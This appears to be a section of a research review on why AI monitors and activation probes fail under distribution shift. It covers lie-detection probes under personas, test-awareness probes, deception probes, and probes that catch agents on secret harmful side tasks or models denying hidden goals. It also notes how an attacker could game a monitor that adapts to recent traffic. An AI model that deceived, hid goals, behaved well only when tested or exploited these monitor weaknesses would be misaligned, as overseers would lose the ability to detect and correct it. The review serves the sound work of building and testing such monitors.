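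*OoD Bench* (2022) had earlier drawn a similar distinction between datasets whose inputs look different in each domain and datasets, such as the coloured digits, in which a correlation with the label changes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had noted that the coloured digits were the only one of their seven datasets in which the domain affects how images relate to labels. It was also the only dataset on which IRM clearly beat ERM under the oracle rule.

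Shortcuts learned from real data can cause serious failures, even if those failures are rare because the data resembles typical deployment. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs from chest X-rays, many of which showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after making the diagnosis, so a model that looks for it can miss the untreated patients who most need the scan. A monitor can similarly rely on a persona prompt, which an attacker can leave out.

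The 2026 version of the paper on misspecified benchmarks recommends looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation. For monitors, a model release or a new type of customer might serve the same purpose.

Average results on a benchmark can also hide harmful shifts within it. For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each of several datasets. They then searched the test data for the largest subset on which models with higher accuracy in training tended to have lower accuracy in the test (a correlation of −0.3 or below).

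| Dataset | Approximate share of test data in the subset |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 75% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 50% |
| Tumour slides from two new hospitals | 25% and 40% |
| Objects in a new photo collection | 30% |
| Animals at a new camera location | 25% |
| Objects drawn as sketches | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was +0.86 across all the test data but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images. Some chest conditions were more common in that subset than in the full set.

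A search like this is bound to find some unfavourable examples, so Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose each subset using one group of models and checked it on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one. These checks make a chance result unlikely, but they don't fully rule out mislabelled examples as a cause. A better classifier disagrees with a wrong label more often, which also produces a negative correlation. That could explain part of the result for toxic comments, where raters often disagree.

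The designer then has to decide which domains matter. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between doing well on average, in the worst domain, and with a chosen probability α. The paper's method minimises the error bound that a classifier meets in a share α of domains.

Suppose monitor A has a 5% error rate on nine kinds of prompt and 60% on a tenth, while monitor B has 12% on all ten. A has a lower error rate on average (10.5%) and at α = 0.9 (5%). B is better only in the worst case. Eastwood and colleagues consider worst-case training too conservative for most purposes because the worst domain seldom occurs. This is reasonable for changes in weather or hospital equipment, but not when attackers can choose the tenth kind of prompt.

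### Causal features against all features

Causal theory suggests keeping the inputs that cause the label and dropping the rest. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this advice on 16 tabular prediction tasks, such as predicting income, unemployment, diabetes or death in hospital. Each dataset had natural domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes data.

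For each task, Nastl and Hardt used existing research to sort the features. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the feature. A broader "arguably causal" group also included features whose influence is plausible or could run both ways. For diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as causal, obesity as arguably causal, and high blood pressure as an effect of the disease. They then trained a range of standard models on each group and on all the features together, choosing settings by accuracy in the training domains.

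Models with all the features were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, in both the training and the test domains, on all 16 tasks. Their accuracy also did not drop more between domains. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains too. IRM and similar methods, which could be run only on the eight tasks with enough training domains, mostly performed within the range of standard models restricted to the causal or arguably causal features.

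Some comparisons were lopsided. For predicting death in hospital, the causal group had only 5 of the 7,491 features, but the theory's guarantee holds only if every direct cause of the outcome is included. Still, the arguably causal group had 1,445 features for the same task and also did worse than the full set. Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict the theory, but conclude that its assumptions rarely hold in data like theirs. They say supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets where those methods do better.

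In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied to Nastl and Hardt by examining how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. They used Nastl and Hardt's own plots for three tasks on which the all-features models had an especially large lead. The relation barely changed for many non-causal features, but it changed a lot for some that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, including place of birth and race for income, and age for public health insurance. Either these features were not causes, or unmeasured factors were distorting their relation to the outcome.

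Their simulation shows what would reverse the result. The outcome is

y = a·x + s·(b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s is 1 in training. To see the effect, take a single feature r, set a and b to 1, and let x, r and the noise be independent with variance 1. The squared errors in the test domain are then:

| Value of s in the test domain | Model with x and r | Model with x only |
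|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (r becomes irrelevant) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (the relation reverses) | 5 | 2 |

The model with both features performs better until the effect of r has fallen by half. In this equation, r influences y as directly as x does, so the simulation is about stable and unstable features, whatever their causal role.

In Nastl and Hardt's experiments, a developer who had kept only the features that experts considered causal would have lost accuracy on every task. The reply explains this practical result but doesn't overturn it, and its evidence comes from 3 of the 16 tasks, with each feature examined separately. But the reply undermines any broader claim that dropping unstable inputs is pointless, because the non-causal inputs it examined were mostly stable.

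A designer's judgment that the system prompt doesn't cause the label is not enough reason to remove the prompt from a monitor's input. The designer should measure whether the prompt's relation to the label holds across datasets. Census and hospital data are also an easier test than a monitor may face, because nobody was manipulating the features to fool the classifier.

### When knowing the domain helps

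IRM and related methods try to remove information about the domain. An opposing line of research gives that information to the classifier, because the same input can need different labels in different domains. For example, suppose the same script for wiping every disk on a network appears equally often in a company's IT tool, where it is harmful 10% of the time, and in a public chatbot, where it is harmful 90% of the time. A monitor that receives only the script can reach at most 50% accuracy, while one that also receives the deployment as input can reach 90%.

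Zhu and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on this benefit, the reduction in error from knowing the domain. Let γ be the informed classifier's margin, the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely labels. The reduction is at most the share of cases where the informed and uninformed classifiers disagree, and at least the average of γ over all cases, counting γ as zero where they agree. In the example, the classifiers disagree half the time and γ is 0.8, so the reduction must be between 0.4 and 0.5, and its true value is 0.4. If one classifier is best in every domain, the benefit is zero. Zhu's team believe this is true of most image benchmarks, which would help explain why ERM is so hard to beat on them.

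A monitor may not be told which deployment it is in, but it can use other recent inputs from the same source. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) works out when these inputs help. Let X be the input to classify, Y its label, E the domain, and S a set of other unlabelled inputs from that domain.

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The other inputs add information about the label | I(S;Y∣X) > 0 |
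| The other inputs add information about the domain | I(E;S∣X) > 0 |
| The domain adds information about the label | I(Y;E∣X) > 0 |

The top row is the goal, and Müller and colleagues prove that it requires both of the other conditions to hold. Those two conditions guarantee it if the set S identifies the domain with certainty, but not in general.

Under pure covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes between domains, but the probability of the label given an input does not. One deployment might get more chemistry questions than another, but the same exchange should get the same label in both. Once the monitor has seen the exchange, the domain gives no further information about the label, so I(Y;E∣X) = 0 and other inputs can't help an ideal monitor, though they may still help a limited one. Zhu's team added a description of the image's style and found that accuracy on PACS rose from 95.0%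 to 95.4% with a small version of CLIP and stayed at 98.6% with a large one.

Designers can test these conditions by training classifiers with and without the extra information and comparing their accuracy. Müller and colleagues did this on two image benchmarks and correctly predicted that other images wouldn't help. In PACS, a single picture already reveals whether it is a painting or a photograph. In OfficeHome, a single picture doesn't always reveal its domain, but knowing the domain did not improve classification.

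Text labels often vary with their source. Zhu's team predicted how individual annotators would rate the sentiment of a sentence on a five-point scale. Adding the annotator's age, region and other details to the sentence raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. That gain is surprisingly large for demographic information, and the profiles may be detailed enough to identify individuals. In another experiment, a model predicted the star rating of a product review. Giving it 20 unlabelled reviews by the same person raised accuracy for new reviewers only from 72.2% to 73.4%. This setup is closer to a monitor reading recent traffic, so its modest gain is probably the better guide to how much context would help a monitor.

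### Switching between an accurate and a robust monitor

Other inputs from the same domain can also reveal that the domain is new. Müller and colleagues use a network that turns a set of inputs into one summary vector, then measure the distance from this vector to its nearest neighbours among the training summaries. If the distance exceeds a threshold set on familiar data, they treat the domain as new and switch from the most accurate classifier to a robust one that ignores the shortcut.

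They tested this on coloured digits, with a robust classifier that they assumed was already available:

| Classifier | Accuracy, familiar domains | Accuracy, reversed colours |
|---|---|---|
| Uses colour | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Ignores colour | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Switches, based on a set of images | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Switches, based on one image | 84.0% | 14.0% |

Switching between the classifiers kept nearly all the accuracy of one and all the robustness of the other, but only when the detector received a set of images. A single red digit looks normal in any domain, so the change shows only in a batch, where most low digits have the colour that used to go with high ones. In a second test, on bicycle rentals, the detector trained without winter data separated winter from the other seasons with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.58 for a detector that received one day at a time.

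A monitor could use the same arrangement, using the context in familiar deployments and ignoring it in unfamiliar ones. This would suit a new customer whose traffic as a whole differs from the training data. It would help much less against one attacker among thousands of ordinary users, because the attacker's messages would barely change the summary. The detector also can't detect a change in the labels alone. If a developer changes its policy on role-play and the conversations stay the same, every summary will still look familiar.

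### Learning from earlier inputs

Gupta and colleagues give the classifier the earlier inputs rather than a summary of them. Their method, in-context risk minimization (ICRM), trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of examples, each sequence drawn from one domain. The transformer predicts each label from the current input and the unlabelled inputs before it. In a new domain, it starts with no earlier inputs and accumulates them as they arrive.

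"Context is Environment" proves that with no earlier inputs, an ideal ICRM classifier makes the same predictions as ERM. As the sequence of inputs from a training domain grows, the classifier approaches the accuracy of one built for that domain, provided the sequence reveals the domain's relevant features. In the paper's model, this guarantee extends to a new domain only if the new domain's statistics are closer to those of some training domain than to those of any training domain with the two labels swapped. The condition is needed because unlabelled examples can't show whether the labels have been swapped.

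ICRM also offers a different route to invariance. In one of their examples, the outcome follows

y = α·x₁ + β·μ₂ + noise

where μ₂ is the average of a second feature, x₂, across the domain. ERM sees only the single value x₂, a noisy substitute for μ₂, and if x₁ and x₂ are correlated it also gets the weight on x₁ wrong. A classifier that can estimate μ₂ from earlier inputs can use one equation in every domain. As with hint matching, the stable rule needs more information, not less.

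Gupta and colleagues tested ICRM on four image datasets, and the table shows average accuracy in new domains.

| Dataset and its domains | ERM | ICRM, no earlier inputs | ICRM, 25 earlier inputs | ICRM, 100 earlier inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters, by writer | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Rotated digits, by angle | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Tumour slides, by hospital | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
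| Small photographs, by type of corruption | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% |

The handwriting result is the best evidence that earlier inputs help. Accuracy rises by more than eight points when the classifier also receives 25 earlier characters by the same person, and for the writer who is hardest to classify, it rises from 59.8% to 69.3%. When Gupta's team trained on sequences that mixed several writers, the gain was much smaller, and accuracy with 25 earlier inputs reached only 81.1%.

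The gain on the tumour data is larger but has a different cause. The classifier shows the whole gain before it has seen any other slide from the new hospital, and seeing more slides lowers its accuracy slightly. Training on mixed hospitals worked equally well. The same type of network trained without earlier inputs reached only 50.1%, so the network's design doesn't explain the gain either. Gupta and colleagues think training on sequences teaches the model better features. Whatever the reason, this result is not evidence that a deployed monitor benefits from recent traffic.

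### The two roles of a prompt

The experiments with unlabelled inputs don't directly address whether to show a monitor the prompt, but a prompt can be part of the input and also identify its domain. The user's message is part of the input, and the label may depend on it directly, as when the monitor checks whether an answer matches a hint. The system prompt is often the same for every conversation in a deployment, so it also describes the domain, much like the annotator profiles. The system prompt "You help network administrators retire old machines" gives a monitor most of the context it needs to classify the disk-wiping scripts. A monitor that sees this prompt would gain little from recent traffic, for the same reason that other paintings don't help with PACS. A context-blind monitor could gain more, because a batch of recent responses might reveal what kind of deployment it is in.

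Müller's three conditions can also hold for a shortcut. If we treat the persona conversations and the ordinary ones in the flat-earther data as two domains, other responses from the same domain help reveal the persona, and therefore the label, unless the response being classified already determines the label. Gupta and colleagues warn that a classifier like theirs might rely on harmful correlations of this kind. A designer should therefore measure the gain from domain information on a dataset left out of training, preferably one in which personas don't predict lies.

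If a monitor adapts to recent traffic, an attacker could also manipulate it by sending a long run of routine administrative requests before asking for the script. None of these experiments covered that risk, because their unlabelled inputs were samples that no attacker had manipulated.

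## Probes tested in contexts they were not trained on

Most domain generalization experiments use images or tables. Von Klinski and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on lie-detection probes, using the flat-earther and 14 other personas with false beliefs. They rebuilt eight probes from earlier work, adapted one of them to chats, and added one of their own. They tested whether each probe could still distinguish a true answer from a false one when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

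### True and false answers under one persona

Five of the personas are real-world types, such as an astrologer and a conspiracy theorist. Five come from fiction, such as a wizard from Harry Potter, and five from history, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer. Each persona has about 100 yes-or-no questions on which it disagrees with the facts. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered each question in one short sentence, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant. After automatic filtering and a manual review, the team kept 1,486 questions on which all three models answered truthfully as the assistant and falsely as the persona. With two answers per question from each model, that makes 8,916 responses.

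The team counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie, even if the statement fits the persona.

In the original data, the system prompt reveals the label. To remove this clue, the team inserted the true answer the model had given as an assistant as its reply to the persona prompt. For example, both the true and the false answer about the Moon landing then follow "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist." In a second control, the team put both answers under the assistant prompt instead.

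The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. A high AUROC means the probe rates true answers as more truthful than false ones. The last column comes from a separate test of obedience, in which the system prompt requires an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]", so a probe scores 1 if it tracks truth and 0 if it tracks obedience.

| Probe | Contrast in its training data | Original prompts | Both under persona | Both under assistant | Obedience test |
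|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | Same true statement after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.170 |
| Zou RepE | Nearly the same | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Stories with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 | 0.393 |
| Cooney "Did you lie?" | Answers after an honest or deceptive system prompt | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 | 0.141 |
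| Cundy DolusChat | True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 | 0.032 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | True and false statements after the same request | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 | 0.105 |
| Marks/Bürger Truth | True and false statements outside any chat | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.766 | 0.070 |
| MacDiarmid | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.090 | 0.956 |
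| Von Klinski and colleagues' own | Statements, plus answers that disobey or obey an order to be wrong | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 1.000 |

The persona affected even the probes that read only the response side. Goldowsky-Dill RepE reads the tokens of the answer, and Cooney's probe reads the model's reply to the follow-up question "Did you lie?". Both probes' AUROCs fell below 0.5 under the shared persona, because attention carries information about the persona into the representations of those tokens. A monitor that received only the answer's text, or the answer re-encoded without its prompt, would have had the same inputs in all three persona columns, so its AUROC could not have changed. Von Klinski's team did not test such a monitor, but it might have done well because these answers state their false claims openly.

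The two earlier probes that stayed accurate, Cundy DolusChat and Marks/Bürger Lie, were trained on data in which true and false replies follow the same prompt, so they could not use the prompt alone as a shortcut. But both failed the obedience test almost completely, so balancing the prompts had left another shortcut in place. Marks/Bürger Lie also fell from 0.672 to 0.215 on Gemma 4 under the shared persona, while DolusChat rose slightly on both Gemma models.

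### What the drop measures

Losing the prompt as a clue does not explain the whole drop. A probe that measured only the persona would have scored 0.5 under the shared persona, because both answers follow the same prompt. Cooney's probe scored 0.328, so it usually rated the true answer as the less truthful one. Under the shared assistant prompt, which also gives no clue to which answer is true, it scored 0.991. The probe was apparently responding to how the answer fitted the prompt.

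The persona control changes that fit in at least two ways. When the model is told to play a conspiracy theorist, a true answer goes against the instruction, and the model would be unlikely to write it. Under the assistant prompt, the true answer follows the instruction and is the likely one. Von Klinski and colleagues found that in the original data, the true answer was the more likely of the pair 83% of the time. A probe trained on data with the same pattern could learn to treat unlikely text as dishonest.

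The inserted answers are a further complication. Averaged over all ten probes, AUROC was 0.778 with the original prompts, 0.676 under the shared persona and 0.798 under the shared assistant prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that inserting text is not enough to explain the drop, since the assistant control also contains inserted answers. That rules out a general loss of accuracy on inserted text, but not a probe that rates inserted text as less truthful. Such a probe would lose accuracy in the persona control, where the team inserted the true answers, and gain accuracy in the assistant control, where they inserted the false ones.

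Separate tests of likelihood and of the persona's beliefs help narrow down the cause. In the likelihood test, the conversation awards points for false answers until the model expects to give another one. In the belief test, the system prompt says that a character called Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree with her. On Llama, Cooney's probe scored at least 0.993 on both tests but only 0.141 on obedience, which makes disobedience a plausible cause of its drop. On Gemma 4, the same kind of probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests and still fell from 1.000 to 0.171 under the shared persona, so some other property of the persona prompts must be responsible, and nobody has identified it.

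Comparisons between the earlier probes are also hard to interpret. DolusChat has 129,776 training responses, while MacDiarmid's probe was built from a single question with two answers. The probes also read different layers and tokens. Goldowsky-Dill RepE and Zou RepE were trained on nearly identical data, yet on Llama, Goldowsky-Dill RepE lost 0.424 under the shared persona and Zou RepE lost 0.097. On Gemma 3 the order reversed, with losses of 0.334 and 0.781. Balanced prompts may well explain why DolusChat held up, but this study doesn't isolate their effect.

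### Training data that sets truth against obedience

The team's own probe allows a cleaner comparison because it is close to Marks/Bürger Lie with one kind of example added. In the training data the two share, the user asks the model to state a fact, and the reply is a true or false statement, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia." Half of these statements are negated so that the probe can't just learn which words belong together.

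The added examples are yes-or-no questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to everything, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set contains both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. The obedient reply is always false, and the models give it more than 99% of the combined probability of the two replies. A probe that treats disobedience or unlikely text as dishonesty will get these examples wrong, so training favours a different signal.

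On Llama, adding these questions to the same facts about cities and translations raised AUROC from 0.885 to 0.975 under the shared persona and from 0.105 to 1.000 on the obedience test. On Gemma 4, the full probe, which also uses chemical element symbols, reached 0.988 under the shared persona, compared with 0.215 for Marks/Bürger Lie.

Part of the improvement over the original Marks/Bürger Truth probe came from the choice of token rather than the new questions. Moving that probe from the last token of the statement to the token that ends the model's turn raised its AUROC under the shared persona from 0.607 to 0.898. Its obedience score rose only to 0.164. The probe became much more accurate on the persona data but still depended on obedience, which tests on personas alone would not have shown.

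As von Klinski and colleagues say, the perfect obedience score is unsurprising because they designed the training data to produce it. The persona results are better evidence, since no training example has a persona. The probe still had trouble with fictional worlds. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for the Harry Potter wizard under the shared persona was 0.693, compared with 0.992 for the conspiracy theorist.

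All of these lies also come from a model following its system prompt. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), which uses detectors for the DolusChat task, reports separate results for spontaneous lies, which the prompt did not request. With all lies pooled, the AUROC was 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The detectors separated instructed lies from true answers almost perfectly, but at the threshold used in the study they flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's. The DolusChat probe's stability under personas is therefore weak evidence that it would catch spontaneous lies.

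### Separating format from purpose

A similar problem affects probes for test awareness, which matter because a model that can recognise tests might behave well only during them. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, such as four lettered options.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Viliana Devbunova varied a prompt's purpose (test or real request) separately from its format. She took real requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and had another model rewrite suitable ones as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For tests in a casual format, she used opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning benchmark. She trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of each prompt. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark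 questions and casual real requests, while the paired probe was trained on all four combinations of purpose and format. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

| Purpose | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

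Devbunova matched the lengths of the standard probe's two sets of training prompts, so the probe was not telling them apart by length. Rewriting casual requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, which suggests that the probe relied on layout rather than formal language. The results were similar at every layer she reported, from the 8th to the 31st.

Her first set of rewrites had understated the problem because some of them accidentally included an answer. The standard probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests, but 94% or 95% after she removed the answers. A rewritten test set can therefore contain its own clues, which may hide the shortcut it is meant to expose.

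The improvement from 94.5% to 7.2% compares probes evaluated under different conditions. The standard probe was not trained on any real requests in benchmark format, whereas the paired probe was trained on 80% of the same pool of examples and evaluated on the rest. The paired probe could also have learned to recognise the sources, since all the real requests came from ShareGPT and none of the tests did. Its results on AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, give this some support, because it classified none of their 920 prompts as tests even though researchers wrote them for testing. Pairing removed the format shortcut on these data, but there is little evidence that it produced a general detector of tests.

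### Instructions and kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured which design choices matter most for one common type of deception probe. To train it, they placed the same true statement after two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. They dropped the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't learn from how the statement ends.

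The two classes then contain the same response text. A prompt-only baseline would classify every example correctly, and a context-blind monitor could do no better than chance. Any difference the probe finds between the classes at the response tokens must come from the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues interpret this difference as a representation of the model's intent to deceive. An instruction to deceive may create such an intent, but the training data can't separate the intent from a record of the instruction.

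The team trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the true statements, the layer and the response tokens. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the choice of response tokens explained 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 0.3%. These shares depend on how widely the team varied each choice, but averaging over different response tokens is unlikely to do much to repair such a probe.

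Natarajan and colleagues then wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, which they chose on a small validation set, reached 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 for each dataset gave 0.797.

The last figure is too optimistic, because the team picked each winner after seeing its test results. They also picked a winner using half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The same probe came first on both halves 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so some of the benefit of matching a probe to a type of deception is real. When they generated new examples of each type, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

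The average hides large differences between behaviours. In a game where the prompt tells the model to lie, the standard probe already scored 0.984. On questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they know, it scored 0.374, and the best targeted probe reached only 0.697. A developer who validated the standard probe on the game would greatly overestimate how well it performs when models are pressured to lie.

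Natarajan and colleagues give an example that resembles the persona results. The system prompt makes the model a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software faults before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with prompts about overt lies did not. They suggest that the standard probe may react to truth-telling when the role calls for a lie. This is similar to how most of the probes that von Klinski's team tested react to disobedience.

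### Where transfer succeeded

Some probes do keep working in new contexts. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, studied a task in which the prompt assigns an action to each of eight nouns, adds some random text, and then asks for the action that belongs to one noun. Models often name the wrong action. The team trained a linear probe to read the correct action from the activations at the end of the question, then compared the probe's reading with the model's answer:

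c = p if they agree, and c = −p if they disagree

Here p is the probe's confidence, and a low value of c suggests the model is wrong. An answer is correct only if it matches the assignment in the prompt, so the label is relational. Because the assignments are random in every example, neither the noun nor the action alone predicts whether the answer is right.

Ravulapalli and colleagues tested whether the probe used the assignment by keeping the list of nouns and actions fixed and changing only the question. A probe that relied on the most recent action, or on which actions were present, would have found the right action one time in eight. The probes' accuracy averaged 37 percentage points above that across 16 models, but ranged from chance to almost perfect.

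The team then froze the probes for six models and changed the vocabulary, the style of the distracting text or its amount. Averaged over the three changes, the error score beat the model's own confidence by 0.100 AUROC, and it did better for every model under each change. When two changes were combined, it still did better for five of the six. The baseline may itself have become less accurate, so these gains don't show that the score's AUROC stayed constant. In the original setting, another baseline based on the spread of probabilities over the possible answers did almost as well as the probe. The task is also artificial, with one-word answers. Still, the monitor used the context and transferred, in a setting where the context offered no shortcut.

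Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, applied the same idea on a much larger scale. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model's final reply is a knowing falsehood. They built 76% of it by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation. The first answer can be true or false, and the reply can be "Yes" or "No":

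| First answer | Reply | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | False |
| False | Yes | False |
| False | No | Honest |

As in the hint-matching example, neither the conversation nor the reply alone predicts the label. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the labels and controlled for transcript length. They added inserted replies to sources where a model had written its own lies, to stop the probe from using insertion as a clue.

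They take a further precaution when they use the probe. After an agent acts, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and score both possible replies:

contrast = s(context, "No.") − s(context, "Yes.")

Like Abdelnabi and colleagues' subtraction, this cancels any shift common to both scores. A high contrast means that denying the action looks much more like a lie than admitting it.

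The team tested these probes on agents in SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of tasks in which an agent does a user's job while secretly carrying out a harmful side task. Few of the training transcripts resemble these long runs. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, slightly above the best text monitors at 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was larger at a 1% false positive rate. For Qwen3.5-397B in SHADE-Arena, the best probe flagged 73% of the steps from the start of the side task onwards, at least 25 percentage points more than a text monitor based on the open model Kimi K3. The team set the thresholds for flagging a step on the test data, so a deployed monitor would probably do somewhat worse.

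The comparison favors the probes because the agent's system prompt describes the side task. The text monitors did not receive that prompt, but the activations that the probes read can contain information from it. A probe might therefore seem to detect sabotage when it has only detected the instruction to commit it.

The test data allow a rough check. Steps taken before the agent starts on the side task count as acceptable, even though the same instruction is already present. For Qwen3.5-397B in SHADE-Arena, the acceptable steps include 11,021 from honest runs and 5,875 from before the start of a side task. A detector that recognised the instruction perfectly and nothing else would rank every bad step above the honest runs and tie with the earlier steps, for an AUROC of

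(11,021 + 0.5 × 5,875) / 16,896 = 0.83

The same calculation gives 0.73 for BashArena. The probes did much better, so they must have used more than the instruction. They could still have combined the instruction with a sign that the run was well advanced, since every step after the side task begins counts as bad. These results also don't show how well the probes would detect an agent that sabotages its task without being told to, which is the same gap that the spontaneous lies exposed in DolusChat.

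### When the context may change the belief

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on falsehoods that can't be identified from the transcript alone. They used eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. A model without that goal could honestly give the same denial. For five of the eight models, a probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. The AUROC was 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the remaining model.

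The team trained one of these models to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but to behave normally with users of the free version. The system prompt states the type of user. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers. When the prompt described a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials.

The monitor may have failed because the prompt changed. Hollinsworth and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that the model in its free-user role doesn't "believe" it has the goal, so its denial is not a knowing falsehood. They define a falsehood by what the model believes in the current context. Von Klinski's team instead compares every statement with the beliefs of the default assistant, whatever role the model is playing. A probe whose score changes with the persona could be working as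 intended under the first definition and failing under the second, so a team has to choose a definition before it can interpret a drop in AUROC. If the aim is to find a dangerous goal before release, a probe that misses it whenever the relevant role is inactive is inadequate under either definition.

When Hollinsworth and colleagues held the number of training transcripts fixed at 39,000, using 28 sources instead of 14 changed the average AUROC on SHADE-Arena by at most 0.005. With 6,000 transcripts, going from one source to several improved some probes by up to 0.049. More transcripts improved results throughout. The small effect of doubling the sources seems to conflict with Noël's finding that new kinds of prompt help more than new tasks. But most FIBS sources already pair true and false replies to the same conversation, so adding a source may do less to break the link between prompt and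 label.

### Moving a probe to another model

A developer that replaces its model usually has to train new probes, because activations in the two models have different lengths and meanings. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by describing each example by its position relative to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors. They join the activations from all layers into one long vector and measure its angle to the vector for each anchor:

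angle(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (|u| |v|))

With 300 anchors, each example becomes a list of 300 angles in any model. A probe trained on these lists can transfer to a new model without new labels.

In each setting Bakker and Louizos tested, the transferred probes kept on average at least 85% of the AUROC above chance that a probe of the same kind achieved on the model it was trained on. AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 for unsafe responses to prompts from BeaverTails, a curated safety dataset, and from 0.875 to 0.836 for Toxic-chat, which contains real conversations. The losses were larger for recall at a 10% false positive rate.

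They also changed the wording around trivia questions while keeping the questions the same. With a minimal prompt, the AUROC of the transferred probes changed by only about one percentage point, while the AUROC of probes used on their own model fell more. This is encouraging evidence that a probe can still work when the prompt changes. But the probes predicted answers to multiple-choice questions, and the new prompt did not alter how the question related to the answer, which makes it a much milder change than giving the model a false belief to defend.

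The probes did worse when the prompts came from a different source. When both the model and the dataset changed, AUROC for unsafe responses was 0.651 when training on BeaverTails and testing on Toxic-chat, and 0.796 in the other direction. The real conversations in Toxic-chat were further from the BeaverTails anchors than the curated prompts were, which may explain part of the drop.

Transfer also depended on the task and the new model. Probes trained on other models to predict the correct trivia answer had an average AUROC of 0.944 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than guessing. A probe trained directly on GPT-OSS for the mathematical task reached about 0.785, so the activations did contain the information, but the probes trained on other models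 could not detect it.

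## What a monitor misses when it sees only the response

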